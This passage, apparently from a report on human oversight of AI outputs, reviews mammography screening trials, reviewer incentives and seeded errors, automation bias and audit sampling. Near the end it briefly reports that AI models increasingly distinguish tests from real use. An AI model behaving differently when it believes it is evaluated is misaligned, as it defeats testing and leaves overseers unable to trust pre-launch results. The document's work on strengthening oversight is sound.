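MASAI also changed several things at once. It removed a reader from most examinations, showed readers the score, and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show what routing would have achieved alone. It's possible that dropping the second reader caused some cancers to be missed, but that the marks helped readers find a larger number of others.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the group the AI rated riskiest, although they were instructed to recall nearly all of them. If they had followed that instruction, false alarms would have risen sharply.

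All four sites were in one region and used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, and their recall rate was low by international standards. The much larger British EDITH trial should help address these limitations. It has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

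### Reopening a case that a reader has passed

An AI score can also trigger a second look after a radiologist has found nothing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this approach that covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. The AI tagged the least suspicious examinations, 56.7% of the total, as "normal" in the reader's worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the AI then showed an alert with the suspicious area marked.

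Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 cases and changed their minds in 1,077. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. The other radiologist might have spotted some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating the benefit when they write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. When the paper came out, nobody knew how many of the women whose alerts radiologists had rejected would later be diagnosed with cancer.

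*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a British study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen that used a later and more sensitive alert. Radiologists saw the AI's opinion only if routine double reading had ended without a recall. They reopened 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. A panel had already reviewed four of the 11 during routine reading and decided against recall. It took about 122 reviews to find each additional cancer, but 63% of the reviews lasted no more than 30 seconds.

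Both kinds of alert came after the radiologist had made an independent judgement and directed them to a particular place. Neither could help the radiologist find a cancer that the AI had also classified as unremarkable.

### What PRAIM's design leaves uncertain

PRAIM reported 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. They could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult images. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of suspicious cases than the AI group.

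Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of ending up in either group, given the radiologists involved and whether the AI had tagged the images as normal. The adjustment made a big difference:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
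| Recalls per 1,000 women, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Adjusting was reasonable because the raw comparison was clearly biased against the AI. But the adjustment more than doubled the relative gain in detection and reversed the difference in recalls, so the conclusion depends on whether it captured the main reasons for radiologists' choices. A check that replaced the AI with a placebo intervention found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring, although the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. PRAIM is good evidence that the alerts find cancers in ordinary practice, but weaker evidence of how large the overall gain is.

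The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in 107,164 such examinations in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). Automation bias would produce such a gap, but the cancer counts are small and the readers differed, so it could have other causes. Any cancers missed through automation bias here would be ones that the AI had wrongly classified as normal.

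### What simulations could not show

In 2022, Leibig and colleagues tested PRAIM's approach, which they called decision referral, on past examinations. The AI classifies the images it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the researchers used nearly 1.2 million mammograms from eight German sites, and one of their test sets contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. The AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, slightly fewer than the average radiologist, but the AI and radiologist together did better than either alone.

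Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) developed CoDoC, a learning-to-defer system for medical images. It learns from past cases which AI scores are more reliable than a clinician's opinion, then uses the AI's score on each new case to decide whether to rely on the AI or a clinician. On British screening data, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

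These simulations showed that people and AI make different mistakes and that a score can help to separate them. But like other simulations of deferral, they assumed that people's behaviour would not change. PRAIM's radiologists read faster when they saw a tag and changed software as they preferred, which nobody could have predicted from an archive of old readings. Simulations can also simplify the human part of screening. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), notes that one German simulation of decision referral used only the first reader's decisions, although the programme normally has two readers.

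Old records also lack information needed to evaluate alerts, because women whom both radiologists passed were not called back for tests. If the AI flags one of these women, a later diagnosis may show that it was right. But the records can't show how many cancers recalls would have found at the time, or whether radiologists would have believed the alerts. PRAIM and GEMINI could answer these questions for the alerts that radiologists acted on.

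A threshold set on old data may also be wrong from the first day of use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past examinations, followed by a run at 12 London sites in which it did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set the threshold with data from 2016. In 2023, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It still ranked images as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem was the threshold. After the researchers adjusted it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

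GEMINI was also partly a simulation. Its alerts were real, but de Vries and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Combined with the alerts, this would reduce readings by up to 31%, or 19% if three radiologists reviewed every reopened case. They acknowledge that the calculation assumes readers would perform just as well under the new workload.

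The boldest proposals leave some images to the AI alone. If radiologists had skipped PRAIM's tagged examinations, they would have done 56.7% fewer readings, and Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian simulation that cut readings by about 70% but missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had originally found. MASAI doesn't directly support either plan, because a radiologist read every woman's images.

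### Carrying the result over to drafted documents

The company in the running example could copy MASAI's routing by having one person read each of the 10,000 documents and a second person read the riskiest 1,000. If those 1,000 contain 80 of the 100 errors, and the two reviewers miss errors independently, the company would catch 70 errors with 11,000 readings. Double reading everything would catch 75 with 20,000. By the earlier figures, reading the 9,000 low-risk documents once loses about $49,000 a month if an error costs $5,000, but gains about $400,000 a month if an error costs $50,000. A missed cancer is presumably closer to the $50,000 error, which is one reason why screening programmes have kept at least one reader for every mammogram.

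The conditions behind the trial's success are harder to reproduce, starting with the score. Transpara scores a standard set of images on a single question, and researchers have tested it against large numbers of confirmed cancers. A letter or legal brief contains many statements, each of which may be wrong in a different way. Software could check whether the cases cited in a brief exist, but that check would not detect a misreading of a real case. Benefit decisions look more like screening, since each ends in an award or a refusal and there are plenty of past cases. However, officials made mistakes in those cases too, so a score trained on them may predict what an official would have decided instead of what the claimant was owed.

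MASAI's readers were also unusually practised. Of the 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience. They could judge the images for themselves. Someone who approves drafted letters between other duties has less practice and may not have the file needed to check them.

Screening has further checks after the first reading, including a second reader, marks or alerts, and a meeting for difficult cases. Most importantly, a recall leads to new evidence. About 70% of the women whom MASAI's radiologists recalled did not have cancer, and further tests established this before anyone treated them. The ScreenTrustMRI trial also gathered new evidence, but for women with normal mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that among such women whom AI rated as high-risk, the rate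 of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high in those who had an MRI scan as in those who did not. A benefits office could similarly send a doubtful decision to someone who will telephone the claimant and ask for the missing payslip, which is likely to achieve more than a second reading of the same draft.

Finally, the Swedish researchers could use biopsies and a cancer registry to find out which women had cancer, including many whom screening had missed. Nothing similar exists for most letters. An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to find a false citation in a brief, but none to point out a good argument the brief omitted. A claimant who is wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, though many won't know they can, and someone who is overpaid has little reason to complain. If the office counts only reported errors, it will learn most about those that someone had both the knowledge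 and the motive to challenge.

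## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

Reviewers can change the catch rate by choosing how carefully to read each document, which the estimates so far have ignored. Careful reading achieves less as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches half of the errors improves one document in 200. At 0.1%, the same care improves one in 2,000 and is just as tiring.

As an AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay reviewers more to make careful checking worthwhile for them, even though there are fewer errors to find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this result the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, a rational employer might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, dropping the review and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable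 system that keeps people engaged.

### What it costs to pay for accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a reviewer who chooses an effort level $e$ between 0 and 1. Effort costs the reviewer $c(e)$ and corrects an AI error with probability $q(e)$. The employer can't observe effort, only whether the final output is right. If the AI's error rate is $p$, the probability of that is

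$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

Suppose the catch rate equals effort, so $q(e) = e$, and effort costs $e^2/2$. If the company pays $R$ for each correct output, the reviewer maximises

$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

which gives $e = pR$. To get a catch rate of 50%, the company has to set $R$ at 50 when the error rate is 1%, and at 500 when it is 0.1%. Nearly all of this money pays for outputs that the AI had already got right. At the 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns an average of 49.50 per output, and one who catches half of the errors earns 49.75.

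Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay is a linear function of the number of correct outputs and reviewers care only about their average earnings, then sustaining any given level of effort requires expected pay of at least

$$\frac{C}{p}$$

where $C$ depends on the effort required. Spot checks don't get around this. If the company checks one output in ten and pays 500 for each checked output that is right, the reviewer has the same incentive as before and costs the same.

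A more elaborate scheme, such as a prize for a perfect month, might do better, but the required pay still grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero for any scheme that depends only on accuracy and pays more for more correct outputs. For reviewers who are indifferent to risk, the minimum that Yin and colleagues derive grows with $\log(1/p)$, which is much slower than $1/p$. It rises by only half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. This is a lower bound, though, and they don't show that any real scheme gets close to it.

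These results assume that pay can't be negative. Fining reviewers 50 for each error they missed would give them the same incentive as a reward of 50 per correct output, and the average fine would be only 0.25 per output. At an error rate of 0.1%, though, the fine would have to be 500. A reviewer who did exactly what the company wanted would still miss half of the errors and pay for each one, so few people would take the job without a higher salary. The company would also have to find the missed errors before it could fine anyone.

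The model also leaves out professional pride and concern for the people an error would harm. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Doctors found cancer in about 1% of the women, either at screening or in the next three years. Screening, which used two readers for each woman, found 81% of these cancers. This suggests people can work carefully for years on a task where about 99 cases in 100 are normal. However, those readers had no AI answer to accept, and Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails.

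### Recruiters who did worse with a better AI

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that tested whether better AI makes people less careful. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew its quality.

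Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was 85% accurate. They spent longer on each application and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with the better AI worked faster and delegated more to it, which Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

This isn't a reason for the company to replace its 99% system with a worse one, and Dell'Acqua doesn't recommend doing so. An AI that is wrong 15% of the time leaves many errors for an attentive person to correct, so inattention lets many errors through. Someone who blindly accepts the output of a 99% system is still right 99% of the time. The experiment does give the company a second reason, besides the prevalence effect, to measure the catch rate again after an upgrade.

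*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In its model, a person divides limited time between projects according to how good they think the AI is. A better AI always improves the combined result if they judge it accurately, but if they overestimate it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range of AI quality a better AI makes the result worse. The company could therefore tell reviewers how often the AI is wrong on each type of document. But a reviewer who correctly believes that 99.9% of documents are fine still has little reason to read closely.

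### Rewarding people for finding planted errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is to stop the reward from depending on the AI's own errors. The company places *seeded errors*, also called sentinel tasks, among the outputs and pays a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. Reviewers know that some errors are seeded but not which. If a share $\rho$ of the outputs contain seeded errors and the bonus is $b$, a reviewer who is indifferent to risk chooses the effort at which

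$$\rho\,b\,q'(e) = c'(e)$$

In the example, this gives $e = \rho b$, which doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. With 5% seeded errors and a bonus of 10, the catch rate is 50%. The company pays the bonus on half of the seeded errors, so the cost is $0.05 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ per output.

| | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward needed for each correct output | 50 | 500 |
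| Average cost per output when paying for accuracy | 49.75 | 499.75 |
| Average cost per output with seeded errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose a reviewer would need $10 to put full effort into one document. That effort is 0.5 in these units, so one unit is worth $20. Paying for accuracy would then cost the company about $1,000 a document at the 1% error rate and $10,000 at the 0.1% rate. Seeded errors with a $200 bonus would cost $5 a document at both rates, but catching half of the errors saves $25 a document at the 1% rate and only $2.50 at the 0.1% rate. Below an error rate of 0.2%, seeding costs more than it saves, even before counting false overrides and the work of preparing the seeded errors.

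In the model, effort only corrects errors, so reviewers never change a correct output. Real reviewers who hope for a $200 bonus may change anything that looks slightly odd. Yin and colleagues pay the bonus only when the submitted output is correct, so reviewers can't earn it merely by flagging a document. The company would also need to deduct something for needless changes, which it could measure on documents it has already checked thoroughly. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers, who respond to the bonus exactly as the theory assumes.

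### Threat images at airports

The longest-running use of seeded errors is in airport baggage screening. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. It also records the share of these threats that each screener detects. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum, and those screeners have to pass a test before they return to work.

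In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images from a European airport. They judged that 34% of the images had a visible fault, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put the threat inside a bag.

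Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which baggage screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show how large the overstatement is, but a high score on projected threats doesn't guarantee that screeners will catch real ones. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

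Seeding may also improve detection without any bonus, because it makes targets less rare, which counters the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In the main task, 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 seeded displays to 250 ordinary ones raised detection on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that people did better because targets seemed more common, not because they received feedback after each seeded display.

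The benefit did not extend to other targets. In another experiment, students had to look for both a T and an O. When the researchers seeded only one of the letters, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because seeding led students to look first at items resembling the letter seeded most often, while the total number of items they looked at stayed about the same.

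This is a serious limitation for the company. If it seeds only wrong dates and amounts, its reviewers may get better at finding those but not at finding misread definitions. The seeded errors need to cover as many kinds of real error as possible, including kinds the company has seen only once.

### Building seeded errors that work

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make seeded errors. The company can alter a correct draft, which is quick and produces as many errors as it needs, or it can reuse old drafts containing real AI errors that someone later corrected. Altered drafts are easier to recognise. If someone changes the notice period in one clause from 60 days to 30, two other clauses may still refer to 60 days, whereas an AI that misread the source would probably have used 30 throughout. The reviewer could learn to look for contradictions and collect the bonuses without opening the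 source.

A collection of past errors gives reviewers realistic practice, but it includes only errors that somebody found, so reviewers practice on errors they were already fairly likely to catch. The company can reduce this bias by adding errors from its audit samples.

Reviewers may also recognise an old draft because they remember the client or notice last year's date. The company should change such details and avoid giving reviewers cases they have handled before. If reviewers start correcting seeded errors much faster than real ones, they have probably learned to recognise the seeded ones.

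An error seeded in a contract can reach the client, unlike a gun projected onto an airport screener's display, which exists only on the screen. Suppose the company seeds 500 documents a month, and its reviewers' catch rate rises from 50% to 60%. They catch 10 more of the 100 real errors, which saves $50,000. But they also approve 200 documents with seeded errors, and accidentally sending out 10 of those would cancel the saving. The company should store the correct version separately and always send that one, whatever the reviewer did with the seeded copy. Reusing old drafts is safer still, since the client already has the corrected document and there is nothing left to send.

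### Changing the feedback instead of the documents

A company that doesn't want to put errors in its documents can change the examples on which reviewers get feedback. Epping and colleagues tried this in a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Participants again had to pick out the cancerous "blasts" among blood cells. A third of the images came with feedback and counted towards the prizes. The other two-thirds were the actual work, and 20% of those showed a blast. Among the feedback images, 20% showed a blast for some participants and 50% for others.

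Balanced feedback reduced misses on the actual work and increased false alarms. When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individual participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and wrongly flagged about 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When 50% were blasts, the two error rates were much closer.

This could cost the company more than it saves. At a 1% error rate, raising the catch rate by 10 points saves $5 a document, but one extra false override per 100 correct documents costs about the same. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a flag leads to a second check before anyone changes the document. If balanced feedback made reviewers flag another 10% of the documents, second checks at $10 each would cost about $1 per document produced. The company would keep most of the $5 if the second reviewer rejected nearly all of the false alarms and confirmed the real errors.

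Epping and colleagues also asked half of the participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. This made it possible to correct the judgements afterwards with

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + \beta$$

where $x$ is the stated probability, $f$ is the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the feedback images, for which the right answers are known. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \ln 3$, for example, the formula triples the odds, so a 30% chance of a blast becomes 56% and the image changes from "normal" to "blast".

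The correction worked only on pooled judgements. When blasts were rare in the feedback, correcting each participant's probabilities separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. Averaging nine of these corrected judgements still gave probabilities that were much too low. In one set of pooled judgements, about 75% of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% were blasts. A further correction to the pooled average cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A majority vote of nine participants answering yes or no missed 28% of blasts.

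Nine readings of a document would cost the company $90, but at a 1% error rate even perfect review saves only $50 a document. The method could still make sense for the 100 major contracts. The participants were also labelling images themselves instead of checking AI answers, and blasts were 20 times as common as the company's errors. The experiment shows that feedback and pooling can change what people miss, but the company can't assume it would get the same 9%.

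### Making people think before they accept an answer

Paying reviewers to work independently is another option. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a simple model of why people accept AI advice too often. If a correct answer earns $\gamma$, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and working out the answer yourself takes effort worth $\lambda$, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

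$$P_{\text{AI}} \ge P_{\text{H}} - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

where $P_{\text{AI}}$ and $P_{\text{H}}$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If the effort is worth $2 and the difference between being right and wrong is worth $20, people will accept the AI's answer even when they would be up to 10 points more accurate themselves.

The researchers tested two bonuses with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Participants could accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves. A control group earned a flat amount for each correct answer. A second group earned less for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus for each image they solved correctly themselves. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

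| | Control | Fixed bonus | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve the image | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |

The fixed bonus almost stopped participants from simply accepting the AI's answers, but it slightly reduced accuracy. Many participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer anyway, and several said they did this to collect the bonus. A company that pays reviewers for opening the source file or commenting on each document should expect similar behavior. The targeted bonus improved accuracy, mainly on the images where people had most to contribute, but participants found the task more demanding and finished fewer images. This bonus also depends on the AI's confidence, so it gives reviewers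 no extra reason to look for errors the AI makes with high confidence.

Other designs try to prompt thought without payment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people engage with a decision before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as by asking for their own answer first. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Judging first did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, so the company should test it before making it compulsory. Reviewers who dislike the step may enter a quick guess to get past it.

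Slowing reviewers down is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists earlier attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. Making people wait before they responded did not eliminate the prevalence effect, and showing them which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not reduce it. Recording people on video improved detection in general, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. A timer that prevents reviewers from approving a document in under five minutes would probably delay approval without making them check anything relevant.

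### Choosing reviewers and setting their hours

Some people are much better at checking than others, so choosing reviewers well may help more than paying them a bonus. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on a study that gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test. Their ability varied widely, and the AI systems performed about as well as the higher-scoring people. David Dobolyi, the lead author, argues that organisations need to measure each reviewer's skill at the task, just as they would measure an AI's.

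The study did not test whether high scorers catch more of an AI's errors. High scorers also agreed with the algorithms more than other people did, so they may be fooled by some of the same faces. The company should therefore choose reviewers by how many seeded errors they catch and how many correct documents they leave alone, rather than by general legal knowledge. Small differences in skill could matter a lot. In a model by Vishnoi (2026), two workers who are almost equally good at checking can use AI in completely different ways, with good checkers gaining from it while others produce worse work.

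Limits on continuous work are common, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Bainbridge's warning that attention fades after about half an hour comes from laboratory research. Rules based on such research require breaks every 20 to 30 minutes in airport screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in some cervical screening.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for the same decline in the daily work of 360 mammogram readers, who set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Readers found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions covering up to 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours. They also got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two readers examined the same women's mammograms in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went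 on, so the order of the cases can't explain the change. An airport study they cite found that screeners who could work for up to an hour, with breaks when they chose, detected as many projected threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

In Norwegian screening, however, the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases of a session. Reading a contract also takes more sustained reasoning than reading a mammogram, and these readers examined half of their cases in 36 seconds or less. Still, the company has little reason to interrupt reviewers every half hour. It would do better to let them choose when to take breaks and make sure the monthly workload leaves enough time for each document.

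### Practice without the AI

An attentive reviewer still needs to know what a good document looks like, and people may lose that skill if AI does most of the drafting. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites several examples from other fields. After experienced endoscopists began using AI routinely, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes in the clinics may have contributed. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code on their own, and on average gained little speed.

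Rare errors may make this worse, because a failure by the AI is an opportunity to learn. *The Institutional Window* (2026) builds on a model by Singh and colleagues to calculate the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how much people learn from working on a case where it fails, and $\gamma$ is how much skill they lose on a case they leave to the AI. For radiology, the paper estimates that people would have to read more than 90% of cases without decisive help from the AI.

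That estimate assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. The paper also considers a version in which such a case teaches a fraction $\kappa$ of what a failure does. If a failure teaches ten times as much as a neglected case erodes, so that $\varphi = 10\gamma$, the required share is as follows:

| AI failure rate | Correct cases teach nothing | Correct cases teach a fifth as much as failures |
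|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 50% | 26% |
| 1% | 91% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% |

The required share still rises as the AI improves, but far less. It depends mostly on how much people learn from checking correct work, which nobody seems to have measured for document review. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a different model, which suggests that much less practice would help. In its simulation, doing 20% of the work without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline. Neither figure comes from observing people at work, so they can't establish how much practice a reviewer needs.

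Singh and colleagues list rules that organisations already use, such as AI-free settings and a minimum number of cases that someone must handle without AI before getting access to it. The oil company Shell requires new employees to frame a problem for themselves before they use AI.

For the company in the example, drafting even 20% of its documents by hand would be far too expensive. If a draft takes an hour and reviewers' time costs $120 an hour (the same rate as $10 for five minutes), 2,000 drafts would cost $240,000 a month, which is more than the company gains from reviewing everything. But if five reviewers each wrote ten documents a month from the sources, it would cost only $6,000. At a 1% error rate, this would pay for itself if it prevented the catch rate from falling by 1.2 percentage points. Comparing their drafts with the AI's would also give the reviewers practice in finding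 the source of a disagreement.

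## Checking that the arrangement works after launch

After launch, the company has to find out whether review works on real documents. Tests before launch can't settle this, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, and the AI may behave differently in tests than in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two.

### Two standards of success

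Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define success: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In their heart-sound experiment, once the AI had deteriorated, participants met the first standard but not the second.

The company could see the same split. Suppose an experienced lawyer who drafted all 10,000 documents without AI would make 50 errors. With the reviewer from the running example, the totals are:

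| AI error rate | AI alone | AI with reviewer | Lawyer alone | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 50 | Better than the AI, worse than the lawyer |
| 0.1% | 10 | 25 | 50 | Worse than the AI, better than the lawyer |

These are counts of errors, not losses. At the 0.1% rate, the reviewer adds errors but still reduces the total loss, though only if the cost of review is excluded. The company should set its standard in terms of losses and decide in advance whether to include that cost.

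The right comparison depends on what would happen without the arrangement. If the company would otherwise send out the AI's drafts unread, it should compare the arrangement's results with those of the AI alone. If a benefits office is replacing decisions that officials used to make, it should also compare them with the results of the officials alone, because the change could leave claimants worse off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes a more demanding goal, "synergy", in which the person and the AI do better together than either alone. In the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, the average combination did not achieve this.

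An organisation can also set a fixed reliability target for the whole arrangement. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the cheapest review rule that meets such a target, then freeze the rule and test it on cases not used to choose it. This guards against picking a rule that did well by luck. They tried it with 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. But if the test replays saved AI answers, it also needs a model of what reviewers will do with the cases they receive. The experiments on deferral show that such a model can easily be wrong, so the organisation still has to check the real results.

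### Auditing outputs that nobody reviewed

The company can't tell from reviewers' findings how many errors it sends out. If it checks only the 1,000 documents in the review queue, it will miss the 20 confident errors among the other 9,000. An audit sample therefore has to include documents that the system did not escalate.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which papers belonged in a literature review, using 316 papers that the researchers had confirmed as eligible. They had checked only papers selected by at least one of four original workflows, so they couldn't count eligible papers that all four had missed. Seven of the 316 appeared in only one of the nine sets, which suggests that others may well have appeared in none.

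An auditor who only rereads the draft will probably miss any error that the reviewer missed for lack of a source. SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, has a much better audit. Each state draws a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances, so they can find errors that left no trace in the original file (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

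If the AI's error rate is $p$, the chance that a random sample of $n$ documents contains no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the company checks *n* documents and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 documents, the limit is about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company has to check about 3,000 documents and find no errors. If it finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes about 6.3.

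Even a good system can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.05%, half of the target, a sample of 3,000 will contain no errors only about 22% of the time. The test is also expensive. If a thorough check takes half an hour and costs $60, checking 300 documents costs $18,000 and checking 3,000 costs $180,000. The company could spread the larger sample over a year by checking 250 documents a month. But if the vendor upgrades the model in June, the documents from January to May are weak evidence about the new version.

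The company should sample the unescalated documents separately, because they contain the AI's confident errors. A sample of 300 from those 9,000 would contain none of the 20 errors about half of the time, so one clean month does not justify less checking. Auditors may also miss errors, and if they catch a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(nd)$. With an 80% catch rate, finding no errors in 300 documents shows only that the error rate is below about 1.25%.

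### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two people who check the same documents separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Anna found 20 of Ben's 30 errors, which suggests that she catches about two-thirds of all errors. If her 40 errors are two-thirds of the total, the total is 60:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

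Together they found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different errors, so about 10 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Even with no other problems, the 95% range for the total is about 50 to 70.

Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing this *capture-recapture* method to software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects counts as one capture. The company has to record which errors each reviewer found, because the totals alone don't show how many errors the reviewers found in common. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where nobody recorded this overlap, but says that knowing it should make them more precise.

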